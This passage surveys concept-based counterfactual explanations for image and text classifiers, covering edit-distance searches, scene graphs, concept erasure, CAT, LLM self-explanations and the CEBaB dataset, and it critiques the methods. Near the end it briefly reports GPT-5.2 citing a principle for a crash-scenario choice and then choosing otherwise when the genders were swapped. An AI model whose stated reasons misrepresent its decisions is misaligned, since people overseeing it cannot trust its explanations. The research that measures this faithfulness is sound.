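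Changing one direction can change more than one thing in the picture. Bender, Kunz and colleagues found that a classifier of railway cars relied on a direction named "tracks", but the edited images often replaced the whole scene with a view down empty tracks. The classifier labeled these images as a freight car. This exposes a flaw in the classifier, but a viewer comparing the original and edited images can't tell how much of the new label is due to the rails and how much to the missing passenger car.

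## Finding the smallest set of concepts to change

Most of the searches described so far favour small changes but don't guarantee the smallest one. "Smallest" is easier to define exactly if each concept is either present or absent. A researcher can then give each edit a weight and add up the weights of the edits that turn one list of concepts into another, or look for a set of concepts that changes the label when all of them are removed but not when only some are.

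### Putting a price on each edit

Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, use a collection of images, each labelled with the concepts it shows. To explain why a classifier chose one class rather than another for an image, they search the collection for an image that the classifier puts in the other class and whose list of concepts can be reached from the original image's list with little editing. They need no access to the classifier beyond its outputs.

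An edit can insert a concept, delete one or replace one with another, and its size is the number of steps between the old concept and the new one in a hierarchy of concepts. In one example, cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, mammals and insects are animals, and a top concept, "thing", includes everything. Replacing a cat with a dog takes two steps (through "mammal"), and replacing a cat with an ant takes four (through "mammal", "animal" and "insect"). Deleting a concept counts as replacing it with "thing", so deleting a cat takes three steps and deleting an animal takes one. Inserting a concept takes as many steps as deleting it.

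Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "living room", and the only concept on its list is a cat. The collection contains three photographs that the classifier labels "veterinarian's office":

| Concepts in the other photograph | Cheapest edit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Replace cat with dog | 2 |
| Cat, dog | Insert dog | 3 |
| Ant | Replace cat with ant | 4 |

A simple count would treat these as equal, since each requires one edit. The hierarchy ranks the dog as the smallest change.

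With longer lists, the method must also choose which old concept to pair with which new one. There are two ways to get from {cat, insect} to {animal}. Replacing cat with animal and deleting insect gives a total of 2 + 2, while deleting cat and replacing insect with animal gives 3 + 1, so the distance is 4 either way. A standard matching algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total without trying every pairing.

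Filandrianos and colleagues divide the size of each edit by the change it makes in the classifier's output, and report the edit with the lowest result, which is not always the smallest edit. If replacing the cat with a dog changes the output by 0.4 and adding a dog changes it by 0.9, the results are 2/0.4 = 5 and 3/0.9 = 3.3. The explanation would then be to add a dog, although replacing the cat is a smaller edit. An explanation can also pass through other images. To get from one bedroom to "computer room", it first adds a person, then two more people and two more laptops. Users can change how much each edit counts, for example to make unrealistic edits count more.

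### Tests on drawn shapes and photographs

Filandrianos and colleagues tested whether the method could find a known flaw in training data. They used CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which every image in one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images for this class, the large cube is always grey. A network trained on this set was 99% accurate on images with the same flaw, but on test images with cubes of random colours, its F1 score for this class was only 0.27 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1).

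To explain the class as a whole, they collected the edits for many images and scored each concept by how often it was added minus how often it was removed. "Grey", "large grey cube" and "large grey" had the highest scores. For a class without a planted flaw, the top additions matched its definition, a large blue sphere and a small yellow one.

This analysis used the test images, which makes the result more convincing. In the training images, every scene in the target class has a grey cube, so the edits would include "grey" even for a classifier that ignored colour.

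They also explained a scene classifier using photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday pictures with labelled objects. They took the concept hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English words. Adding a child changed the classifier's label from "bedroom" to "playhouse", and adding a cat changed it to "veterinarian's office". The classifier had mislabelled both photographs that these edits led to, so the edits point to possible weaknesses in the classifier.

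Other findings may come from how Filandrianos and colleagues chose their photographs. They picked photographs that contained a bed or a dining table, so beds were bound to be common in every class. This may be why the edits that led to "veterinarian's office" did not remove beds, though they concluded that the classifier associates such offices with beds. They also picked many of the photographs for showing people, which may be why edits towards "computer room" often added people but never computers. They took this to mean that people matter more to the classifier than computers do.

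A more basic limitation is that the method compares existing photographs and never changes one. The counterfactual is therefore always a real image with a known label, but two photographs differ in many ways, and the lists record only some of them. The "playhouse" picture may also have had bright walls or toys on the floor, and the classifier could have responded to those. Filandrianos and colleagues see the need for annotated images as the main practical drawback. They suggest using object detectors to produce the lists or, in fields such as medicine, paying experts to write them.

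### Adding the relations between objects

A list of concepts omits the relations between them. An image of a man riding a horse and an image of a man standing next to one both give the list {man, horse}, so the distance between the images is zero even if a classifier labels only one of them "rodeo". *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) instead describes each image by a scene graph, in which objects are points and relations are labelled lines between them. An edit can then change a relation, so an explanation can be that the classifier would have answered "rodeo" if the man had been riding the horse.

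Graphs are much harder to compare than lists. A fast algorithm exists for lists because the distance between two paired concepts does not depend on the other pairs. In a graph, pairing a man with one person rather than another also determines which relations match, so the choices depend on each other. Two scenes with ten objects each have 10! = 3,628,800 possible pairings, before counting insertions and deletions. Finding the exact distance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and the method needs the distance to every candidate image.

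Dimitriou and colleagues therefore estimate the distance with a graph neural network, which embeds graphs so that similar ones are close together. *Structure Your Data* reports that this method comes closer to the results of an exact calculation, and needs fewer edits, than an earlier method that does not properly account for relations.

*U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos et al., 2026) lets the user choose among three levels of detail. The simplest uses sets of concepts. The next uses sets of sets, which can keep related concepts such as "man", "riding" and "horse" together. The most detailed uses full graphs, with two ways of estimating the distance between them. A supervised network trained on pairs of graphs with known distances is more precise, but works only for graphs available during training. A graph autoencoder needs no known distances and can handle new images. *Graph Edits for Counterfactual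 Explanations* (Chaidos, Dimitriou et al., 2024) compared supervised and unsupervised networks for this task, and *SCENIR* (2025) uses a graph autoencoder to find images with similar content.

The experiments with U-CECE used bird photographs and Visual Genome, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects and relations. People and large vision-language models judged the counterfactuals from the graph networks to be equivalent in meaning to those from exact edit distance, and often preferred the ones from the graph networks. Estimating the distance therefore seems to do little harm to the quality of the explanations. The preference also suggests that the image with the smallest edit distance is not always the one people consider closest. But these judges only compared images, so their opinions are not evidence of what the classifier responded to.

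*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested the edits more directly by applying them to the photograph and checking when the label changed. Ordinary vision networks changed their labels much later than large vision-language models. A list of edits can therefore describe the difference between two classes well and still fail to change an ordinary network's decision.

### Erasing concepts from the embedding

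In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues work inside the classifier instead. Like CounTEX, their method maps the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space and back, and it takes its concept vectors from captions. But it erases concepts rather than searching for weights. A concept's strength is the cosine similarity between its vector and the embedding, and erasing the concept should set this to zero while leaving the other strengths unchanged.

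A strength can be negative, which means that the embedding points away from the concept. Erasing "flight" from a picture of a car, for example, may move the embedding towards "flight". For this reason, Canizales and colleagues mark each concept in an explanation as positive or negative.

They define two kinds of explanation. A contrastive explanation (in a narrower sense than elsewhere in the literature) is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the label. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the label no matter which other concepts are erased. A set is "minimal" if no concept can be dropped from it without losing this property, though smaller sets may exist.

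Suppose a classifier labels an image "ship" and the vocabulary has only three concepts. The label survives if "harbour" remains, or if "bay" and "sea" both remain:

| Erased | Remaining | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Harbour, bay, sea | Ship |
| Harbour | Bay, sea | Ship |
| Bay | Harbour, sea | Ship |
| Sea | Harbour, bay | Ship |
| Bay, sea | Harbour | Ship |
| Harbour, bay | Sea | Other |
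| Harbour, sea | Bay | Other |
| Harbour, bay, sea | Nothing | Other |

The abductive sets are {harbour} and {bay, sea}, and the contrastive sets are {harbour, bay} and {harbour, sea}.

A contrastive set must contain at least one concept from every abductive set, because any abductive set left unchanged would be enough to keep the label. {Harbour, bay} contains "harbour" from one abductive set and "bay" from the other. Likewise, an abductive set must contain at least one concept from every contrastive set. Under this duality, each kind of explanation consists of the minimal sets that overlap with every set of the other kind, so the sets of one kind determine those of the other.

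Canizales and colleagues adapted a search algorithm that uses this duality. On the ship example, it could proceed as follows:

1. It erases all three concepts, and the label changes. It then tries to restore them one at a time. Restoring "harbour" brings back "ship", so "harbour" stays erased. Restoring "bay" does not, so "bay" is unnecessary. Restoring "sea" as well brings back "ship". The result is the contrastive set {harbour, sea}.
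2. An abductive set must overlap with {harbour, sea}, so the algorithm keeps only "harbour". The label stays the same, which makes {harbour} an abductive set.
3. It looks for another overlapping set without "harbour" and tries "sea". The label changes, so erasing "harbour" and "bay" works. Neither can be restored, which gives the contrastive set {harbour, bay}.
4. The only set that overlaps with both contrastive sets and leaves out "harbour" is {bay, sea}. It keeps the label, and neither concept can be dropped.
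5. No candidates remain, so the search is complete.

### Reducing each check to one calculation

An abductive set must preserve the label no matter which of the other concepts are erased. With a vocabulary of 300 concepts and ten in the set, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations to check.

Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that if an embedding keeps its original label with some concepts erased, it also keeps that label when another concept is restored. They therefore need to test only the case where every concept outside the set is erased, which takes a single forward pass through the final layers. The ship table satisfies this assumption. It would not if "harbour" alone gave "ship" but "harbour" and "sea" together gave "lake".

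For contrastive sets, they proved that a similar shortcut works without the assumption. Under the full definition, a set is contrastive if erasing some or all of its concepts changes the label. If erasing only some of them changes the label, those concepts form a smaller contrastive set, so the larger set is not minimal. To identify a minimal set, it is therefore enough to check that erasing the whole set changes the label and that erasing any smaller part of it does not.

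### Three ways to erase

Erasing "sea" by subtracting the part of the embedding that lies along its vector also weakens similar concepts such as "bay", just as adding "sofa" can raise the score for "bed" in CCE.

Canizales and colleagues propose a method called Ortho, which finds the closest embedding that has nothing along the erased vectors and the original amount along all the others:

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t), where G = CᵀC

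Here z is the original embedding, r is the new one, and the columns of C are the concept vectors. The list t gives the desired amount of each concept, which is 0 for concepts being erased and the current amount for the rest. G⁺ is a generalised inverse that corrects for the overlap between vectors.

Removing one concept while protecting a similar one requires a larger change to the embedding. If the two concept vectors have a similarity of 0.5, the change is about 15% longer than with simple subtraction, and at 0.9 it is 2.3 times as long. A larger change makes the edited embedding less likely to resemble that of any real image.

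They compared Ortho with two existing methods. SPLiCE rewrites the embedding as a mixture of a few concept vectors and leaves out the ones to be erased. The rewriting itself loses information, and with the network VGG19 it often changed the label before any concept had been erased, so they did not use SPLiCE there. LEACE uses examples with and without a concept to find the smallest transformation that prevents any linear classifier from detecting it, but it has to compute a new transformation for every combination of concepts. The duality-based search took five to ten minutes for 700 images with Ortho or SPLiCE, but often exceeded a ten-hour limit with LEACE.

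### How the explanations vary

The experiments covered CLIP (used as a classifier), ResNet18 and VGG19. Each classified RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land. Canizales and colleagues explained groups of images with the same outcome, such as all correctly classified cars, by counting how many images shared each explanation. The following are the most common contrastive sets for three groups, with the share of images they apply to:

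| Correctly classified images | Ortho | SPLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, ResNet18 | Drive, flight, animal, wild, hunter, farm (19%) | Civic (47%) | Wheel, barrier (89%) |
| Deer, CLIP | Wildlife, hunting, rack, forest (24%) | Goat (41%) | Hunting (58%) |
| Frogs, CLIP | Reptile, insect, snail, pigeon, beef, wheat (10%) | Reptile (99%) | Insect, monarch (78%) |

Within each row, the classifier and images are the same, so the differences come from the erasure method. Someone who used only SPLiCE would conclude that "reptile" is essential to recognising frogs, but with Ortho they would usually have to erase several other concepts too. Canizales and colleagues found that no method was consistently best.

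Duality helps explain why Ortho's contrastive sets are so long. With Ortho, keeping only "reptile" preserves the label "frog" for 94% of the images, and keeping only "snail" and "wheat" preserves it for 57%. If many small sets are each enough to keep the label, changing it requires erasing at least one concept from each set.

Some of these concepts are also close to the class itself. Canizales and colleagues removed words that were too similar to the class names, but "taxi" and "van" remained among the explanations for why ResNet18 failed to recognise trucks. "Civic" may refer to the Honda Civic, so it is not very informative to learn that an image would no longer be classified as a car without it.

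To test whether explanations carry over to unseen images, they randomly split each group in two and compared the most common explanations in each half, up to the top five. These remained stable in most cases. With thousands of possible sets, this is very unlikely by chance, so the explanations reflect something systematic. But an error in CLIP or the maps would affect both halves in the same way, so stability does not show that the explanations are correct.

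In the four groups that the paper examines most closely, at least one erasure method covered every image with five or fewer explanations. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets. In a mix of several groups, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the images, which suggests that the explanations are specific to the outcomes they describe.

However, "every image" leaves out those that kept their label even after all the concepts had been erased, because Canizales and colleagues excluded them before the analysis. With a vocabulary of 150 concepts, all three methods could change CLIP's label for at least 75% of RIVAL-10 images, so up to a quarter had no explanation. Adding concepts would help explain more images, but it also makes the search slower.

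### Odd concepts

Canizales and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to judge which concepts were relevant to each group. Fully plausible explanations outnumbered fully implausible ones, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. CLIP did best and VGG19 worst. For cats, VGG19's most common abductive set was "milk", which was enough to keep the label for 57% of the images.

They suggest that such explanations can reveal spurious correlations, although they also think VGG19's poor result may come from the maps. The vocabulary is another likely cause on the satellite images. It came from captions of everyday photographs, so the search has to choose from words such as "plate", "tennis" and "peanut" to describe farmland. If "plate" comes up, the classifier may be responding to a shape or colour for which the vocabulary has no better word.

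Canizales and colleagues also read some explanations as signs that the classifier distinguishes between the meanings of a word. One explanation for "ship" combines a positive "bay" with a negative "velvet". They suggest that "bay" can also describe the colour of a horse, and that the lack of "velvet" rules this meaning out. But the ambiguity is in the word, and only CLIP's text network processes the word. The classifier receives an image of a ship, so the explanation may reflect CLIP's concept vector for "bay" more than it reflects the classifier.

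### Where minimality breaks down

Canizales and colleagues tested monotonicity by starting with explanations they had found and adding up to ten random concepts, one at a time. If monotonicity held, the larger sets would still work. The larger abductive sets worked in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the group, and the larger contrastive sets worked in 72% to 94%. The researchers conclude that the guarantee for abductive sets holds only "in a probabilistic sense".

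Their lists of common explanations contain a clearer failure. When ResNet18 correctly labelled satellite images "annual crop", keeping only "plate" preserved the label for 99% of them with Ortho, yet erasing only "brown" changed it for all of them. So for almost every image, "plate" alone preserved the label, but restoring every other concept except "brown" changed it. This violates monotonicity, which requires that restoring concepts never changes a preserved label. Because the label can change while "plate" remains, "plate" is not really sufficient for these images.

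Some of the reported sets are not minimal either. For permanent crops that CLIP mistook for highways, the contrastive set {solar, court} applies to 92% of the images and {solar} to 51%. At least 43% of the images must therefore have both sets, although "court" is unnecessary if erasing "solar" is enough. This is probably because the algorithm shortens a set by testing one concept at a time, as in the ship example. Without monotonicity, this can miss a smaller set that works. The proof about contrastive sets does not solve the problem, because it assumes that all the smaller sets have been checked.

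### What remains after erasure

Erasing a concept in CLIP's space does not fully remove it from the classifier. Canizales and colleagues checked this with separate concept vectors, learned in the classifier's own space from labelled images. In ResNet18, mapping an embedding to CLIP's space and back gave "horns" a score of 0.65. Erasing "horns" in between lowered the score only to 0.42.

Erasing a concept can also affect others that it should leave alone. In another example, "wheels" had a score of 0.92 before any mapping. The score fell to 0.79 with "wheels" erased, but also to 0.84 with "ears" erased. The maps may account for part of both drops, and they clearly distort the scores for VGG19. Mapping its embedding to CLIP's space and back, without erasing anything, lowered "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44 and raised "wings" from almost 0 to 0.33.

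Finally, Canizales and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the concepts in some contrastive sets from the photographs themselves. For example, they replaced the sea and freight in pictures of ships with a white background. Of the edited images, 96% kept their original label, although erasing the same concepts from the embedding had changed it. The edited images still had positive strengths for the concepts that were no longer visible. Canizales and colleagues infer that the network fills in such concepts from context, so that a ship on a white background still suggests the sea. The vector for "sea" may also partly represent ships, in which case erasing it from the embedding removes some of the ship as well.

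## Explaining text classifiers through topics

Word-level counterfactuals leave the reader to work out what the changed words have in common. In *Let the CAT out of the bag*, Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021) try to identify this common property with CAT (contrastive attributed explanations for text). CAT makes a small edit that changes the label, then reports which topics the edit added or removed. It comes from the same line of research as CEM-MAF, but uses topics where CEM-MAF uses attributes such as bangs and makeup.

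One example uses AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes: world, business, sports, and science and technology. A classifier labelled the headline "US shows flexibility on Israeli settlements" as world news. CAT inserted "virtual" before "settlements", and the label changed to science and technology. The topics reported as added were "arts" and "cryptography", and the topic reported as removed was "Middle East".

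### Proposing and scoring an edit

CAT finds its edits as follows:

1. It ranks the words by their influence on the classifier's output, using a method called integrated gradients. (The paper describes CAT as a black-box method, but this step needs the classifier's gradients.)
2. It replaces an influential word with a blank, or inserts a blank next to it. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, then proposes words that fit the context, which helps to keep the text fluent. CAT can also delete words.
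3. It scores the likeliest proposals with the objective below and keeps the best ones.
4. If one change is not enough, it repeats the process on the edited texts.

The topic scores come from 23 classifiers covering 42 topics. For 22 of the topics, Chemmengath and colleagues trained one yes/no classifier per topic on HuffPost headlines. For the other 20, they trained a single classifier on posts from internet discussion groups, which divides its probability among the 20 topics. CAT runs these classifiers on the original and the edited text, and reports a topic as added or removed if its score changes by more than a threshold τ, which is 0.3 for the HuffPost topics and 0.05 for the discussion-group topics.

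The search solves

max over x′:  maxᵢ |sᵢ(x′) − sᵢ(x)| − βN + λ · max over j ≠ y of (fⱼ(x′) − f_y(x)) + η · p(x′) − ν · d(x′, x)

Here x is the original text, x′ the edited text and sᵢ the score for topic i. The first term rewards a large change in at least one topic. N is the number of topics that change by more than τ, so the second term keeps the list of topics short. In the third term, y is the original class and fⱼ is the classifier's score for class j. Since f_y(x) is the same for every edit, this term rewards a high score for some other class. The term p(x′) uses BERT's scores for the new words to measure fluency, and d(x′, x) counts the words inserted, deleted or replaced.

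Chemmengath and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the topic terms with a headline that calls many technologies a waste of time and money. Replacing either "technologies" with "jobs" or "time" with "investment" changes the label from science and technology to business. They prefer "jobs" because "investment" adds little to a headline that already mentions money.

The published weights seem to work against this preference. β is set to 3, but the first term cannot exceed 1 if topic scores are probabilities. Suppose "jobs" raises one topic by 0.6 and "investment" moves none by more than 0.04. The topic terms then total 0.6 − 3 = −2.4 for "jobs" and 0.04 for "investment", so "investment" scores higher if the other terms are equal. None of the values tried for β, from 1 to 5, gives a net reward for a reported topic, though the code may scale the terms differently. The weights were also chosen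 by reading the explanations for 50 texts, which favours explanations that look sensible.

### Comparison with other editing methods

Chemmengath and colleagues compared CAT with two other methods, MiCE and GYC. MiCE fills blanks with a language model adapted to each dataset. GYC, from *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020), steers a text generator towards another class. The comparison used 500 texts from each of four datasets: AG News, Yelp reviews (positive or negative), DBpedia entries (14 classes) and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. GYC and MiCE work with different kinds of classifier, so the researchers reported CAT's results separately for each comparison, and CAT changed the label every time in both.

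| Other method and dataset | Its flip rate | Its edit distance | CAT's edit distance | Its fluency | CAT's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GYC, AG News | 42% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| GYC, Yelp | 70% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| GYC, DBpedia | 72% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| MiCE, AG News | 100% | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| MiCE, Yelp | 99% | 0.35 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| MiCE, DBpedia | 81% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
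| MiCE, SNLI | 100% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.14 | 1.03 |

Edit distance is the number of word changes divided by the length of the text. Fluency compares how hard the edited and original texts are for a language model to predict, and a score of 1 means they are equally hard. GYC produced no valid edits on SNLI.

CAT had an advantage on three of the datasets because it can move to whichever other class is easiest to reach, whereas GYC and MiCE need a target class in advance. Yelp has only two classes, so the comparison there is fairer. CAT still changed far fewer words than either method on Yelp, which suggests that its search finds smaller edits.

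### Two user studies

Chemmengath and colleagues then ran two studies in which a total of 75 volunteers with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics guessed how a classifier had labelled AG News headlines. Participants saw the original headline, an edited version and the label of the edited version. With CAT, they also saw the topics. One study (37 people) compared CAT with GYC, and the other (38 people) compared it with two versions of MiCE. Both also included a version of CAT without topics.

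People guessed the classifier's output more accurately with CAT than with GYC or MiCE, but CAT without topics did about as well as full CAT. Participants did rate CAT's explanations as more complete, sufficient, satisfying and understandable when they included topics. As in the CEM-MAF study, people liked explanations that named a property, but there is little sign that the names helped them predict the classifier's output.

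The task was also a weak test of understanding. The class is often obvious from the headline, and the label of the edited version rules out one of the four options. The studies had no group that guessed from the headline alone, so they do not show how much any explanation helped. One participant was unsure whether to guess the article's real category or the classifier's prediction.

### A word's effect and a topic's effect

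An SNLI classifier decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence describes a sink as "freshly polished chrome" and the second calls the sink chrome-coloured. CAT replaced the second "chrome" with "rust", and the label changed from entailment to contradiction. The obvious explanation is that a chrome sink is not the colour of rust. CAT's output instead listed "space" as an added topic and "graphics" and "electronics" as removed topics. Chemmengath and colleagues explain these topics by saying that rust is a problem in space exploration and that "chrome" suggests laptops or web browsers.

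In another pair, two women hug while a man looks at the camera, and the second sentence describes everyone as taking naps. CAT changed "naps" to "photos", which changed the label from contradiction to neutral, and listed "graphics" as an added topic and "electronics" as a removed one. Chemmengath and colleagues think the "graphics" topic makes sense and helps build trust in the model. Again, a simpler reason is that people who are hugging cannot be napping but might be taking photos. In both pairs, the correct label depends on how the two sentences relate, which the topic scores do not measure.

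The problem is clearest in a pair about two outdoor workers who are talking "while on break", followed by "people on sidewalk", which the classifier labelled as entailment. When CAT replaced "break" with "lawn", the label changed to contradiction, and CAT reported that the topic "electronics" had been removed. Chemmengath and colleagues link "break" to electronics and take the lost topic as a clue to why the new label was contradiction rather than neutral. But the difference between a lawn and a sidewalk would explain the contradiction without electronics.

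Changing the word changed the classifier's label, so the prediction depends on the word. But this does not show that the classifier relies on the topic, because the edit affects the label and the topic score separately, and the classifier never receives the topic score.

CAT lists "electronics" as a removed topic in four of the paper's ten SNLI examples. The only electronic item in these four is the camera in the hugging example, and the edit doesn't remove it. This is possibly because the discussion-group classifier has to divide its probability among 20 topics even when none fits. It may assign everyday sentences to "electronics", and a shift of just over 0.05 is enough for CAT to report a change.

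An experiment could separate the two claims by changing the topic and the location independently. Replacing "break" with "holiday" would probably lower the electronics score too, but would not specify the workers' location. If the label stayed at entailment, losing the topic would not be enough to change it. A second edit could keep "lawn" and have the workers talk about a radio, which should restore the electronics topic. If that brought back entailment, and equally long additions about food or the weather did not, the topic would matter. Researchers would need to check the topic scores after each edit and repeat the test on many pairs. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) includes a prompt that could be adapted for this, in which a language model edits text until a named concept has the intended label.

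CAT could provide a check that takes less work, because it scores many candidate edits that leave the label unchanged. If "electronics" disappears just as often in those edits, its disappearance doesn't explain why the label changes in others.

Topics may be more useful across many texts. Chemmengath and colleagues suggest looking for gender bias in a classifier that directs customers' messages to support departments. One edit might remove a pronoun and another might replace "mother", but both could affect a topic such as motherhood, which would reveal a pattern that is hard to see from the separate words. They do not test this, and they concede that "good explanations require good attributes", because news topics rarely help with sentiment. For example, when CAT changed "rude" to "perfect" in a Yelp review, it listed "cryptography" as an added topic.

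### Asking a language model for the edit

CAT fills in blanks one at a time, but a modern language model can rewrite a whole sentence on request. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) found that such rewrites were fluent but, on one dataset, changed the label much less often than a search with access to the classifier's internals.

In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) asked three open language models for minimal edits that would change a BERT classifier's label. A single request worked for only 16% to 42% of AG News articles, depending on the model. Testing each edit on the classifier and asking again if it failed raised the rate to as much as 97.5%. Retrying helped more than feedback did. With the smallest model, a single request worked 31% of the time, retrying without feedback 74%, and retrying with the best feedback 80%. But the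 edits also became larger. For one model, the similarity between the original and edited articles fell from 0.86 to 0.47.

*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) extended CAT's search to explain why a language model gave a particular response to a prompt. Its method doesn't use topics, but masks and refills parts of the prompt until the new response contradicts the old one. It found a contradictory response for 75% to 85% of prompts. Asking a language model once for a minimal edit produced one for only 12% to 15%. The search could try many edits, so much of its advantage may again come from checking and retrying.

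### Asking a model about its own decisions

A language model can also act as the classifier and suggest an edit that would change its own answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models this way. On short film reviews, 42% to 99% of the edits led to the intended label. On maths problems, where the model had to revise the question to reach a new answer, six of the seven models succeeded less than 10% of the time.

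The maths results changed sharply when the earlier conversation remained in the model's context. One model's success rate rose from 0% to 86%, presumably because the context included the target answer. A fair test must therefore present the edited text in a new conversation.

A successful edit may still be much larger than necessary. The smallest edit that works is rarely possible to find in free text, so *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses small tables turned into sentences. Its income dataset contains every combination of 80 ages and 24 education levels. Collecting a model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations reveals which one is closest to the original but gets a different prediction.

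Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. When they asked for a counterfactual without mentioning size, 97% of the answers on the income data were valid, but they usually changed far more than necessary. Asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 often set every feature to its maximum. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, validity on the income data fell to 36% because the edits were now too small to change the prediction. Only 15% of the answers to this request, across all three datasets, matched a smallest valid change. More capable models were not clearly better, and telling one model to predict its own behaviour step by step hardly helped.

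Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a clearer benefit from model size on film reviews and sentence pairs. The smallest models' edits changed the model's own label 4% to 51% of the time, compared with 87% to 94% for the largest models. They call this rate "faithfulness", but it measures validity, and a needlessly large edit can also be valid. Most edits stayed fairly close to the original, although they could not compare them with the smallest possible edit. The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

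Asking the model to name the words behind its decision before editing them made the edits match the words that people had marked as evidence more closely, but it did not make them change the label more reliably. An explanation can therefore agree more with human judgment without describing the model more accurately.

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, showed models their own edits before asking which words had mattered. They then had each model rewrite only the words it had named and checked whether the label changed. With the better of two prompting methods, the rate of label changes rose by 0 to 8 percentage points on samples of 100 reviews.

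Results for explanations in ordinary prose are more positive. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answer to a similar question. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

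## Rewriting a text with one concept changed

CAT edits a few words and then looks for topics that describe the edit, whereas other methods start from the concept. A researcher chooses a concept, such as service quality in a restaurant review, and has a language model rewrite the review so that only this concept changes. The researcher then runs the classifier on both versions, and the difference between its outputs is the concept's effect.

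Most of the methods described so far look for a change that would flip the decision. Here the researcher has already picked the change and wants to know how much it matters. If x is the original text, x̃ the rewritten text and f the classifier, then

individual effect = f(x̃) − f(x)

average effect = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(x̃ᵢ) − f(xᵢ))

where n is the number of texts. Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive, and a language model changes the service from bad to good in three reviews:

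| Review | Original | Rewritten | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food, rude waiter | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Cold soup, rude waiter | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Superb food, slow service | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The average effect is 0.15. If the classifier labels a review positive when the predicted probability is above 0.5, all three labels stay the same, so none of the rewrites is a valid counterfactual, even though service clearly affects the predicted probability. With more than two classes, f returns a list of probabilities, and the effect is a list of differences, one for each class.

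### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

The accuracy of these estimates depends on the quality of the rewrites. To provide a standard for judging the estimates, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable, changing one of four aspects each time: food, service, ambiance or noise. The new version had to be positive about the aspect, be negative about it or leave it out, and keep everything else the same. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". Five people rated each of the 15,089 resulting texts from one to five stars.

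The ratings make it possible to compare a classifier with human readers. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The classifier ranks the aspects in the same order as people do, but seems to give too much weight to service and ambiance. (The two columns may not cover exactly the same reviews.)

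Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effects on the classifier without access to the human rewrites. A simple baseline used another review with the desired combination of aspects as the rewrite. For the BERT classifier, only two of the six other methods matched or beat this baseline on any measure. Concept vectors predicted the direction of the effects no better than random guesses, though that method, unlike the baseline, had no information about which way the aspect was changing.

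Human rewrites are costly because each new task needs a new set. CEBaB employed 254 workers. Its roughly 12,800 rewrites cost about $3,200 at 25 cents each, and labelling them cost extra. That is affordable for short restaurant reviews, but rewriting medical notes would require experts.

The rewrites are also imperfect. One pair in CEBaB is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" CEBaB treats the two as differing only in ambiance, which is negative in one and not mentioned in the other. But the overall opinion also changes, and the rating rises from one star to five. In 176 cases, two rewrites had the same original and the same goal. Their ratings mostly differed by no more than one star, but the average effect of service is also one star. This noise largely averages out over many reviews, but it can be larger than the effect for a single review.

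Even a careful editor can only guess what the customer would have written if the meal had been better. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) therefore calls the rewrites "approximate counterfactuals".

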